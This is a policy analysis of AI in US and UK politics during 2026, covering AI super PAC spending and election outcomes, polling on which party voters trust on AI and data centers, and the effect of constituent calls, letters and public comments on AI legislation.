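The attacks made him more famous. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) describes him as a nationally recognized cautionary tale and says another part of Silicon Valley then came to his rescue. Without the attacks, he might not have received Public First's money.

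### Scott Wiener in San Francisco

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, won California's 11th district in November. He had written a 2025 California law that, like the RAISE Act, requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Public First also supported him, and in October it gave another $3 million to a super PAC backing him, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

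The simplest explanation for the different results is that Wiener started better known than Bores. California has 40 state senators and 52 members of the U.S. House, so each senator represents more people than a House member. Wiener had represented San Francisco in the state senate since 2016, and most voters in the House district had already seen his name on a ballot. New York has 150 Assembly members and 26 House members, so an Assembly district has about a sixth as many people as a House district, and most voters in the 12th district had never been able to vote for Bores.

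Wiener's win shows that a candidate can write an AI safety law and still reach Congress, but it isn't evidence that the law won him votes. San Francisco voters also knew him for his work on housing, and a Democrat was going to hold the seat whoever won.

### The groups and their donors

Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants light regulation under a single national standard. It says that it supports strong guardrails but that Congress should set them. It spends on Democrats through a super PAC called Think Big and on Republicans through one called American Mission. A newer affiliate, Building the Future, promotes data centers.

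The network's main committee had raised $75.5 million by the end of March, almost all of it from four people, according to Federal Election Commission (FEC) filings collected in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each. The network has announced a total of more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). That figure includes money raised by affiliated groups, one of which is a nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors, and it may include pledges that were never paid.

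The Campaign Legal Center, a government ethics group, filed an FEC complaint about how the network reports its spending. The complaint alleges that American Mission and Think Big each sent more than 90% of their spending to two Delaware companies, hiding which firms made the ads (Bloomberg Government, *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says*, 2026).

Public First formed a few months after Leading the Future to oppose it, and supports stronger federal and state AI rules. It has a Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy, and a Republican arm, Defending Our Values. Public First Action, the nonprofit at the center of the network, said in June that it had raised more than $80 million (Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026)). Anthropic had contributed $40 million by November (Gage's *The AI factions* (2026)).

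Anthropic required that its donation to Public First not go to elections, Sledge reports, although a gift for other purposes can free up money for campaigns. Calling Public First's campaign spending Anthropic money is therefore partly misleading. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million himself, and some of the company's researchers also donated to the network's super PACs. The crypto billionaire Chris Larsen, an Anthropic investor, funds a separate super PAC, You Can Push Back, which also supports AI regulation.

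Two smaller groups try to make support from the AI industry a liability for candidates. Guardrails Alliance gets money from AI workers and from unions representing teachers and professors. The group would spend $1.2 million against three House candidates whom Leading the Future had supported, according to *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026). Tomorrow Together, led by two Democratic operatives, announced $4 million in spending against Republicans. According to Gage, the groups share the view that the problem with AI is who controls it, not the technology.

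Pro-regulation super PACs had spent $44.4 million by November 6, compared with $27.9 million by light-regulation ones, according to Gage's count from Transformer's tracker. The light-regulation figure is probably a little low, since Hashim and Irwin had already counted $28.4 million from Leading the Future and its affiliates in mid-October. Sataua cites a different tracker that put the total for both camps at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Leading the Future finished the year with over $20 million unspent.

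### How the candidates did in November

Both networks supported candidates of both parties, so it is possible to compare camp with party. The table lists candidates named by Gage, Sataua, Curi or White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. It omits Leading the Future's many wins in safe seats, and some candidates received the support in a primary.

| Group | Democrats it backed | Republicans it backed |
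|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future (light regulation) | Won: Moskowitz. Lost: Gomez | Lost: Graham, Flint, Buckhout, Feely |
| Alliance for a Better Future (conservative, pro-AI) | None | Lost: Collins, Rogers, Hinson, Marshall |
| Public First (pro-regulation) | Won: Wiener, Rutinel, Poindexter, Brooks | Won: Ricketts. Lost: De La Cruz, Marques, Singer, Mealer |

Five of the six Democrats won, compared with one of the 13 Republicans. Public First had the same donors and aims in both parties' races, but all four of its Democrats won and four of its five Republicans lost. A candidate's party predicted the result much better than which AI group supported the candidate.

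In Florida's 25th district, the networks backed opposing candidates. Public First's Republican arm spent about $857,000 on Scott Singer, and Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent about $260,000 on Representative Jared Moskowitz. Moskowitz won by five points, but he was a Democratic incumbent in a very good year for Democrats, so his win is weak evidence of support for light regulation.

Sources disagree about how much was spent on Leading the Future's largest general-election loss, the South Carolina Senate race in which Annie Andrews beat Darline Graham. Gage gives $3.2 million from FEC records and mentions press reports of $4.8 million, while White gives nearly $4.1 million. Andrews's campaign had put one super PAC's spending at more than $1.1 million on its website. Sataua's figure of $4,801,981 is the best available because Sataua names both committees involved, American Mission and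 Building the Future, and covers the whole election cycle. The lower figures probably leave out a committee or some of the late spending. Building the Future alone spent $400,000 on Graham in October.

By Gage's count, all 11 targets of the two groups attacking AI money lost. Both groups targeted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so the 11 targets were only 10 people. Nine were Republicans running in a Democratic landslide. If each of the 10 had a 90% chance of losing anyway, and the races were independent, the chance that all 10 would lose would be about 35%. The true chance would be higher, because a national swing affects many races at once.

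Jimmy Gomez was the only Democrat among them, so the wave can't explain his loss. He lost his Los Angeles House seat to Angela Gonzales-Torres, a democratic socialist, after Guardrails Alliance spent against him. The attacks on his AI industry support may have helped her. But Gomez was already vulnerable to challengers from the left, having won only about 51% of the vote against another Democrat in 2022.

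### Why a super PAC's win rate says little

Groups can raise their win rates by backing candidates who are likely to win anyway. Suppose a super PAC supports 50 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and 10 who each have an even chance. It would expect to win about 88% of its races even if its ads changed no votes.

Leading the Future copied its strategy from Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024 to reward allies and punish opponents. Fairshake claimed a success rate of about 92% in 2026. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

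Attack groups can choose their races the same way. Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance announced most of their spending in October, when polls already showed which Republicans were vulnerable. A group that waits until then can target those candidates and claim credit if they lose.

Heavy spending doesn't guarantee a win either. Crypto groups spent more than $64 million in Ohio to defeat the Democrat Sherrod Brown and keep Husted in office, and Brown won. Husted might have lost by more without that money. Ads can also have more influence in primaries, where most of the AI money went, so the November results are a poor measure of its effect.

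A super PAC could get a better estimate by running a precinct experiment like Coppock, Green and Porter's in primaries. It would show ads about AI in some areas, ads about health care in others and no ads in the rest, which would separate the effect of the issue from the effect of the money. Neither network appears to have published such a test.

### Spending as a threat

A super PAC can influence politicians even if its spending doesn't change any votes. A legislator who sees a colleague face an $8 million attack may decide that sponsoring an AI bill isn't worth the risk. If the legislator expects a one-in-ten chance of a similar attack, the expected spending against them is $800,000, a large sum for most state legislators. Spending on one race may therefore deter hundreds of politicians.

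Leading the Future's spending in New York fits this strategy. By the summer, it had spent about $8 million opposing Democrats and nothing opposing Republicans, according to White's newsletter, Citation Needed. It had spent almost exactly that much against Bores, so it appears to have concentrated its attacks on one conspicuous target. Bores warned during the campaign that the spending would deter other lawmakers from trying to regulate AI.

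The threat works only if the target loses and other politicians believe the money was responsible. Fairshake met both conditions in 2024, when Brown lost his Senate seat and the group took credit almost immediately. White argues that Fairshake's influence in Congress depended on lawmakers' fear of it, and that Brown's return has given them less reason to fear it. Bores also lost, but the winner supports AI regulation too, Calvin describes the margin as narrow, and Leading the Future did not publicly celebrate.

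Later events suggest that the threat was weak. Lasher called for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. In Utah, the Republican state legislator Doug Fiefia had refused to drop an AI transparency bill under White House pressure, and he criticized AI super PACs during his campaign. He won his June contest for a state senate seat and said he would keep working on AI policy. Leading the Future also spent $200,000 supporting Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas, even though he co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act.

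These cases can't rule out deterrence, because a politician who gives up on a bill before introducing it leaves no public record. Reporters could find and interview only the people who defied the industry. Comparing AI bill sponsorship before and after the attacks on Bores began could test whether legislators with serious primary challengers cut back more than others did.

Pressure against AI money can also change behavior, and in 2026 donors backed away most clearly. Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation to Leading the Future after OpenAI employees objected. A representative of Ron Conway, a technology investor and major Democratic donor, said Conway regretted giving to the group. The group then reported no new donations for the third quarter. These decisions reflect the views of AI workers and Democratic donors more directly than those of voters.

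There is less evidence that candidates turned AI money away. They can refuse donations to their own campaigns, but they can't stop a super PAC from spending independently on their behalf. They can only ask it to stop or publicly reject its support. Lasher campaigned on his lack of backing from AI companies, and Andrews attacked Graham over the industry's support for her, so some candidates thought voters disliked this money. It is unknown whether voters changed their choice because of it.

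Leading the Future became more cautious as the general election approached. It had spent only $7.4 million on general-election races by October 26, and Sledge found that just 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested ones. Campaign finance and industry observers told Sledge that the groups had realized how unpopular AI had become. If they are right, public opinion changed how the groups spent money rather than how people voted. But Fairshake had an established strategy of spending on safe candidates before the backlash against AI, and Leading the Future may have been saving money for 2028.

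## Whether either party owns the issue of AI regulation

AI super PACs could support candidates of both parties in 2026 because neither party had a settled position on regulating AI. Most people choose a party in a general election, so voters who see no difference between the parties on AI can't express a view on it through that choice, however strong the view is.

### How a party comes to own an issue

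Issue ownership is a lasting public belief that one party handles an issue better than the other. The political scientist John Petrocik set out the theory in *Issue Ownership in Presidential Elections* (1996), arguing that a party earns its reputation through a long history of attention to a problem, usually one that matters to the groups that support it. American voters have tended to trust Democrats on social welfare and Republicans on crime and defense. Candidates gain when voters think about issues their party owns, so campaigns often argue over which problems matter instead of how to solve them.

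Petrocik also described short-term issue ownership, which he compared to a lease. When inflation, a failed war or a scandal happens under one party's president, the other party gains an advantage on that issue, which it can lose once conditions change.

Patrick Egan, another political scientist, found in *Partisan Priorities* (2013) that parties don't reliably get better results or propose more popular policies on the issues they own. The owning party differs in that its activists and politicians put the issue first and want the government to spend money and pass laws on it. If Egan is right, a party could come to own AI regulation by visibly working harder to pass it, even if voters liked the other party's rules just as much.

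As a rough test, a party owns an issue if its lead on that issue is larger than its general lead and lasts when the party becomes unpopular. A lead in one poll isn't enough, because in a year when most voters prefer Democrats, Democrats will lead on many issues they don't own.

### Which party voters trust on AI

Before the 2024 election, voters had no clear favorite between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on AI regulation. In an August 2023 poll reported by Axios (2023), 35% of Democrats had a lot of trust in Biden to oversee it, while 40% of Republicans had a lot of trust in Trump. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters in January 2024 to compare the two, the largest group was unsure.

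Later polls that asked about the parties found no clear leader on AI. Democrats and Republicans were almost tied in a December 2025 survey for Navigator Research (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025, *Views of AI and data centers*) and in an NBC News poll in March 2026 (Smith, 2026, *Poll*). In the NBC poll, fewer voters chose either party on AI than on any other issue. A Fox News poll in April put Democrats ahead by five points, within its margin of error (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*).

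Polls in September differed on which party voters prefer on AI. Republicans led by two points in the New York Times and Siena poll, and AI was the only issue on which they led, according to *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026). Democrats led by 13 points in the Quinnipiac University poll.

| Source | Date | Democrats | Republicans | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | January 2024 | 32% (Biden) | 29% (Trump) | 36% not sure, 3% both equally |
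| Russell and colleagues | December 2025 | 23% | 25% | 52% neither or don't know |
| Smith | February–March 2026 | 19% | 20% | 33% neither, 24% about the same |
| Balara | April 2026 | 51% | 46% | 3% |
| Rothschild | September 2026 | 40% | 42% | 18% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026 | 42% | 29% | 13% no difference, 16% no opinion |

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a late September AP-NORC survey in which about four in ten Americans trusted neither party on AI and nearly two in ten trusted both equally. These people, almost 60% of the public, could not express a view on AI by voting for either party.

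Much of the variation in the last column probably comes from the answers pollsters offered. When Navigator Research added the option "don't trust either party" in October 2025, trust in each party on issues other than AI fell by between 6 and 12 points (Harty and Cousens, 2026, *SPECIAL REPORT*). Partisans' answers on AI fit this pattern. In the Fox News poll, where almost everyone chose one of the two parties, 84% of Republicans chose their own. In the AP-NORC survey, only about half of Republicans and half of Democrats did, and roughly three in ten of each said neither party was better equipped. Many partisans evidently name their own party on AI when they have to, even though they see little difference between the two.

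The campaign doesn't seem to have given more people a preference between the parties. In the three surveys that found a majority without one, the share was 52% in December, 57% in March and almost 60% in late September. The questions differed, so these figures don't show that the share rose, but it should have fallen if the campaign had made the parties' positions clear.

The gap between the Siena and Quinnipiac results is harder to explain. The two polls gave Democrats similar leads on the economy (7 points in Siena's and 6 in Quinnipiac's), and Siena's gave them the larger lead on immigration, so Quinnipiac's sample wasn't simply more Democratic. Many voters may have had no firm answer, so that small differences in wording or in the preceding questions could change what they said. That seems more likely than a shift in opinion during the two weeks between the polls, when industry leaders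 were calling for a slowdown and Trump was resisting one. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, based on interviews from those weeks, described a significant Democratic advantage, but the AP-NORC interviews came later still and showed no clear advantage for either party.

Even the Democrats' 13-point lead on AI in the Quinnipiac poll fails the rough test of ownership, because it was about what their general popularity would predict. In the same poll, they led by 12 points on which party should control the House and by 24 points on health care, an issue they do own.

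Dissatisfaction with Trump hasn't turned into trust in Democrats either. In the AP-NORC survey, 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI. UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026) found that 57% thought he had handled it poorly, up seven points since March. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told Ortutay and Sanders that the president was letting AI companies do whatever they wanted, but she didn't expect Democrats to do better. She said politicians in Washington were "all just sitting there."

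### The Democratic lead on data centers

Democrats may have a stronger claim to the issue of data centers. Hart Research, a Democratic polling firm, surveyed voters in battleground districts for the advocacy group Climate Power after the midterms. Democrats had a 21-point advantage on AI data centers, where neither party had led in August, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). These voters also said, by 56% to 20%, that Trump and Republicans had put data centers ahead of the American people.

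Climate Power has an interest in this result. It campaigns for clean energy, and it used the memo announcing the findings to urge the new Democratic majority in Congress to make technology companies pay for new clean power. Democrats are more likely to agree if they believe the issue helped them win. Voters who had just elected Democrats would have favored the party on many subjects, so not all of the 21 points are specific to data centers. The change since August is more interesting, if both surveys asked similar voters the same question.

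Democrats had made the issue a visible priority, which is how a party earns a reputation, according to Egan. In a memo citing AdImpact, Climate Power reported that $311 million was spent on ads that mentioned AI data centers, including $234 million by Democrats and $71 million by Republicans. The total is well above the $173 million that Otterbein and Thompson reported for the general election by late October, perhaps because it also includes the primaries and the last days of the campaign.

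Republicans and Democrats in Congress are also much further apart on data centers than on the rest of AI policy. On Newsweek's 1-to-5 scorecard, Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centers and Democrats averaged 1.97, while the parties' averages were close on safety, jobs and the economy, regulation, and national security. Close averages can hide divisions within a party, since a party split evenly between 1s and 5s has the same average as one whose members all score 3. If the averages are a fair guide, voters could have used party to choose a candidate on data centers but not on safety testing.

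Republican voters don't share their representatives' enthusiasm. In the UMass Poll, Republicans opposed a data center in their community by 52% to 18%, and even the strongest supporters of Trump's "Make America Great Again" (MAGA) movement opposed one by 42% to 25%. Democrats' advantage may therefore depend on Republican officials continuing to disagree with their voters. A Republican who adopted Tony Fabrizio's script, and allowed only projects that covered their own costs, would remove much of the difference between the parties.

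### Divisions among Republicans

Trump has sided with the AI industry more clearly than most of his party. He wants data centers built quickly and has tried to limit state regulation. In December 2025 he signed an order telling his administration to sue and withhold funds from states that regulate AI, according to Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*. That essay argues that the order broke with the populism of Trump's movement by favoring technology executives over consumers, and that candidates of either party could take advantage of this break.

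Some Republicans had already objected. Politico's *Poll* reports that Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida opposed preemption and promoted an AI "bill of rights," which failed. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas turned against data centers in rural areas. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, who has said that AI works against the working man, joined the Democratic senator Mark Warner on a bill to collect data about AI's effects on workers. *AI Is Shaping Up to Be America's Next Political Fault Line* (Urwin, 2026) adds that Steve Bannon, once Trump's political strategist, attacked the idea of speeding up AI.

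Trump's voters are split too, though few want no rules at all. In Politico's May poll, only 13% of them said the federal government should stay out of regulating AI, while about three-quarters wanted either strict rules or broad principles. They were more divided over whether to put safety ahead of beating China. Among Trump voters who didn't identify with MAGA, 54% put safety and good regulation first even if China developed AI faster. MAGA voters split evenly, with 42% for safety and 42% for developing AI as quickly as possible to beat China.

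MAGA supporters sided more with the industry when the alternative was a pause in development. In the October CNBC poll quoted by Political Wire, they preferred letting companies keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulations, by about two to one. The two polls are compatible, because someone can want safety rules without wanting development to stop. They suggest that a Republican could support testing requirements without offending most of the base but would have more trouble supporting a pause.

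The disagreement between the White House and Republican governors is also partly about who should make the rules. Politico found that 59% of Trump voters preferred federal regulation and 24% preferred leaving it to the states. That preference doesn't mean they wanted states blocked while Congress did nothing. In the Institute for Family Studies experiment, red-state voters reacted badly to Republican candidates who backed preemption. A federal law with real requirements might satisfy many of the same people.

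### Divisions among Democrats

Democrats can criticize Trump's approach without agreeing on an alternative. In September, Rothschild described them as emphasizing the urgency of AI without having a common plan.

Some Democrats have close ties to the industry. When Hakeem Jeffries, the party's leader in the House, set up a commission on AI policy, critics objected to the members he chose. According to Urwin, they pointed to Representative Ted Lieu's favorable views of Google and Representative Josh Gottheimer's purchases of stock in Nvidia and Microsoft. Leading the Future also had a super PAC to support Democrats, so a Democrat who favored light regulation could expect help in a primary.

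The AI industry's critics within the Democratic Party want different things. Populists object mainly to who profits and who pays. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator allied with the Democrats, called for a national moratorium on data centers, and Urwin reported in March that Democrats had refused to back it. Safety advocates such as Alex Bores and Scott Wiener want developers to test their most powerful models and report serious incidents. Neither proposal would give the other group what it wants, whether that is lower electricity bills or model testing.

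By November, more Democratic candidates were promising moratoriums, but the party's governors mostly weren't. Climate Power counted at least 14 sitting Democratic governors who had required or proposed that data centers use clean energy and cover their own costs, NJTODAY.NEWS reported. They had reason to stop short of moratoriums, since in the December 2025 survey by Russell and colleagues, Americans favored building data centers with protections for consumers and the environment by a net 44 points, but slowing or stopping construction by only 4. Opposition hardened during 2026, so support for slowing or stopping construction has probably grown since. But the governors' policy of making companies pay is close to what Fabrizio recommended to Republicans, so neither party can easily claim it as its own.

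### Whether voters are dividing by party

Majorities in both parties have supported regulation for years. In 2023, Fox News found that 82% of Democrats and 71% of Republicans considered federal regulation of AI important. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, *AI Toplines* (2026), 64% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans supported a formal safety review for advanced models after reading arguments on both sides. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found a larger gap, with 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans saying the government had done too little. Republicans may have heard that question as criticism of a Republican administration.

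The parties divide more clearly over AI's dangers and the race with other countries. In September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The Pew Research Center (2026) found that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats thought it was important for the United States to lead in AI. Goddard's *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026) describes a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. They were split on whether to slow down and risk falling behind other countries, and Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritize keeping the lead.

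These gaps may be growing. In June 2025, the Pew Research Center found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. In the September 2026 AP-NORC survey, about three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. The two surveys asked different questions, which could explain much of the apparent growth. An annual survey of companies' reputations provides better evidence because it repeats its measure. Axios (2026) reported that OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Trump's return to office and his alliance with technology executives probably contributed.

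An experiment published in 2025 suggests that the direction of the partisan divide could depend on what people compare AI with. In *Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Globalization*, Magistro, Borwein and colleagues ran a conjoint experiment with 6,000 people in the United States and Canada. Each scenario involved either generative AI or offshoring (moving work abroad), and varied whether jobs were lost or gained and whether prices rose or fell. Respondents preferred AI to offshoring overall, American Democrats most strongly. Support for AI varied more among Republicans and Canadians.

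The experiment was conducted only once, so it can show a partisan divide but can't support the claim, made in a summary of the study, that such divides are growing. The result also doesn't show that Democrats liked AI, since they may have disliked offshoring more. The finding about prices is more useful for campaigns. Respondents reacted at least as strongly to changes in prices as to changes in jobs, so a party that wanted to turn people against AI might do better to link it to higher bills than to predict unemployment.

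### What ownership would bring

If one party owned AI regulation, its candidates would have a reason to keep raising the subject, and its leaders to give it time in Congress. Voters who wanted stricter rules would also know which party to support. At present, a legislator who passes a good AI bill may win little credit for the party, because most people don't associate the subject with either party.

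A drawback of one party owning an issue is that the other party may turn against the policy. Politicians have little reason to help their opponents succeed on the opponents' best issue, and voters loyal to a party often follow its politicians. Ownership has both helped and hurt climate policy. Democrats have long had the advantage on the environment, and in 2022 they passed the country's largest climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act, without a single Republican vote. In 2025 Republicans repealed much of its support for clean energy without a single Democratic vote.

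In Annenberg's figures, 53% of Republicans think the government has done too little to regulate AI. If polarization cut that share to 30%, overall support for regulation would drop only from about 67% to 60%, assuming Democrats, Republicans and independents are each a third of the public. But Republican senators who blocked a bill would then be siding with most of their own voters. With 54 Senate seats, Democrats would need at least six Republican senators to end debate on most bills, and a Republican president could still veto the result.

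Ownership would help most where one party can pass laws alone, as in many state governments. For a federal law, safety advocates may be better off while both parties are competing for the issue. Matt Levendusky said of the Annenberg Public Policy Center's results that either party could gain by convincing the public that it had the right approach. Bill McInturff, a Republican pollster who worked on the NBC News survey, called the issue "up for grabs."

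The 2026 campaign may have begun to give Democrats ownership of data centers, but so far their advantage looks more like what Petrocik calls a lease. It appeared within about three months, while an unpopular president was defending the industry, and it could end when he leaves office or his party changes its position. There is little sign that the campaign began to give Democrats ownership of AI regulation. They take control of Congress in January 2027 and will then have a record on AI that voters can judge. Pollsters could test for ownership by repeating the same question, with "neither" as an option, and by checking whether any Democratic lead on AI outlasts the party's general lead.

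## Calls, public comments and petitions on AI legislation

Voters who see no difference between the parties on AI can still tell officials what they want by calling or writing to a legislator, answering a government request for comments, or signing a petition. Published counts suggest that very few people who want AI regulated have done any of these.

### Calls and letters in the fights over AI bills

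In the summer of 2025, when the Senate was considering a long moratorium on state AI laws, Fight for the Future's web page *Stop the AI regulation moratorium* connected callers to their lawmaker's office and gave them a script. 5 Calls' *Protect State-Level AI Regulation* offered a similar script that opened with the caller's name, city and ZIP code. *Urgent*, an appeal on an online forum, asked readers to spend five minutes contacting Senate leaders and to call their own senators every day.

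The public can't find out how many people called Congress about AI legislation, because members don't publish their phone logs and the Freedom of Information Act doesn't cover Congress. A campaign group can count the calls that people start through its own tool, but none appears to have published a total for the preemption fights. Opponents of preemption instead publicized letters signed by legislators and organizations.

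| Proposal | Signatories | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, mid-2025 | 260 state lawmakers from all 50 states | Campaign group (Public Citizen) |
| Ban on state AI laws in a defense spending bill, November 2025 | More than 250 organizations | Campaign group (Demand Progress) |
| Three-year preemption in the draft Great American AI Act, June 2026 | 203 state legislators from 42 states | Office of a state senator who led the effort |

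According to Public Citizen's *Congress Should Heed State Lawmakers’ Request to Oppose AI Preemption*, the first letter came from 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent, so opposition among state lawmakers crossed party lines. But preemption would have taken power away from those lawmakers, which gave them a reason to object even if no constituent had mentioned AI. The lawmakers who signed the 2026 letter, described in Senator Michael Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026), had the same reason. The parents' groups, unions and artists in Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025) may have many members, but an organization can sign a letter without asking them.

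The governors' offices in California and New York also do not appear to have released tallies of calls and letters from the public on California's SB 1047 and SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act. SB 1047, a 2024 bill by Scott Wiener, would have made developers of the largest AI models guard against catastrophic harm. More than 100 current and former employees of AI companies signed a letter supporting it before Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Wiener's later bill, SB 53, became law in 2025. In December 2025, campaign groups organized a letter in which more than 150 parents asked Governor Kathy Hochul of New York to sign the RAISE Act without weakening it.

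### How congressional offices log a call

In a typical congressional office, an intern or junior aide answers the phone and records the caller's name, address, and position on the bill in a database. Emails and letters go into the same system. Staff check that the person lives in the member's district or state, group messages on the same subject, and send everyone in the group the same reply. The member usually sees a summary, such as 212 people for a bill and nine against, perhaps with one or two memorable letters.

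This process explains why the 5 Calls script starts with a ZIP code. It also suggests that part of the *Urgent* appeal was less useful than it seemed. The Senate leaders it listed represent South Dakota, New York and South Carolina, so most readers who called them would not have been constituents. Calling the same office daily may also add little if the office counts callers rather than calls. A reader familiar with the Senate debate replied that daily calls about parliamentary procedure might not change any minds and recommended explaining what was wrong with the moratorium itself.

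Congressional staff say personal emails matter more than form emails. The Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that works with congressional offices, has asked aides what would influence a member who had not yet decided on an issue. About nine in ten said individually written emails from constituents would have at least some influence, compared with roughly half for form emails. Aides have a reason to say they listen to constituents, so the gap between the two figures is more informative than either figure alone.

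### Whether contact changes votes

The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers randomly choose which legislators hear from the public. In *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?*, Bergan (2009) worked with advocates of a workplace smoking ban in New Hampshire. Supporters of the ban emailed a random selection of state legislators. The emails appeared to raise support for the bill by about 20 percentage points.

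In *Call Your Legislator*, Bergan and Cole (2015) repeated the test with phone calls. They randomly assigned Michigan's state legislators to receive either calls from constituents in favor of an anti-bullying bill or no calls. A few dozen calls made a legislator about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill.

Both effects are large for such a small effort, but the estimates are imprecise because Michigan has only 148 state legislators. Randomly splitting 148 evenly divided legislators into two equal groups could easily produce a gap of up to 16 points by chance, although taking party into account would narrow that range.

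The results may not carry over to Congress either. New Hampshire's House has 400 members, who each represent only a few thousand people and have no personal staff to read their email. A member of the U.S. House represents about 760,000 people and employs aides to handle thousands of messages, so a few dozen more could easily go unnoticed. The aides in Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues' experiment also trusted businesses' letters more as a guide to local opinion. Contact is most likely to matter on an AI bill in a state legislature, where members hear little from the public and many have not settled on a position.

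No one appears to have run such an experiment on an AI bill. A campaign group could run one cheaply by randomly choosing half of a state's districts, asking its members there to call about a bill, and not asking members in the other districts until after the vote.

### The campaign to write to British lawmakers

The most detailed figures on constituent contact about AI risk come from ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) says that more than 30,000 people sent more than 160,000 messages to American and British lawmakers between December 2024 and January 2026, an average of about five each. The number of people is a better measure of participation than the number of messages, because an American who writes to both senators and a representative sends three messages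 at once.

The British part was small. lgonza writes in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* that about a quarter of ControlAI's 200,000 mailing-list subscribers are in the United Kingdom, and that they have sent more than 10,000 emails. If all the emails had gone to the House of Commons, each of its 650 members would have received about 15 in well over a year, which is still noticeable for one subject. By comparison, mySociety, a charity that runs a popular website for writing to British politicians, says in its *Impact report* that it helped 80,015 people contact their representatives in a year on all subjects combined.

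By May 2026, 125 British lawmakers had signed ControlAI's statement calling for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. Of these, 93 sat in Parliament and 32 in the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* says lawmakers support the campaign partly because they have received thousands of messages from the public. But lgonza and a co-author attribute only about five to ten signatures directly to the emails, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 sent. Most of the rest followed private briefings by ControlAI's staff, who held more than 160 meetings and persuaded roughly half of the lawmakers they met who had not already supported the campaign.

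The estimate comes from members of a group that works with ControlAI and includes some of its staff. Those ties could lead them to exaggerate the effect of the public's emails, but they attribute less to the emails than ControlAI's website implies. The estimate may not capture an indirect effect of the emails, since lawmakers who have heard from constituents about superintelligence may be more willing to accept a meeting.

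ControlAI could measure the effect of the emails by randomizing them, as Bergan did. About 7% of members of the Commons had signed by May. If the group asked only subscribers in a random half of the constituencies to write, it could reliably detect a difference between 7% and 14%, but it would probably miss a smaller effect.

The same assessment compares ControlAI with the Big Ask, a campaign for a climate change law that the environmental group Friends of the Earth started in 2005. Around 200,000 people wrote to their members of Parliament, and 412 members signed a motion of support. The government announced a bill 18 months after the launch, and it became law in 2008. Climate change was already a familiar subject, and more than 100 organizations backed the campaign, so the letters were not the only reason the law passed. Far fewer people have written as part of ControlAI's campaign on superintelligence.

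Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that more than 70 members of both houses of the UK Parliament asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back a ban on superintelligence, and that the government said this was not the right approach.

### Comments on the White House AI Action Plan

Comments on a government plan can range in effort from an email to a legal brief. In February 2025 the White House asked for advice on its AI Action Plan, a statement of the Trump administration's AI policy. By the March 15 deadline it had received 10,068 responses it considered relevant, according to NITRD, the federal research office that published them. The White House (2025) called this a "huge volume" and said it reflected Americans' deep interest in AI.

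*What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), by the innovation policy think tank IFP, used AI to sort the responses and found that 9,313 of them (93%) came from individuals. About 95% of these concerned copyright, often the use of artists' work to train AI without permission. That leaves fewer than 500 individual responses on all other AI subjects, including jobs and catastrophic risk. IFP also judged over 90% of the individual responses to be very short, negative and without substance.

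Organizations sent the long responses. IFP extracted 4,784 recommendations from 721 of them, including 605 about collecting evidence of AI's risks, for example by requiring developers to test their models. Companies developing the most advanced AI tended to avoid that subject and focus on infrastructure and deregulation.

Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, also sorted the responses with AI but discarded only 485 as unserious, off-topic or vague, including one that read, "Please bring some data centers to Utah!" The two analyses evidently differed on whether a brief objection counts as policy input. For example, a two-line complaint that AI companies steal from artists contains no proposal, but it makes clear what the writer wants stopped.

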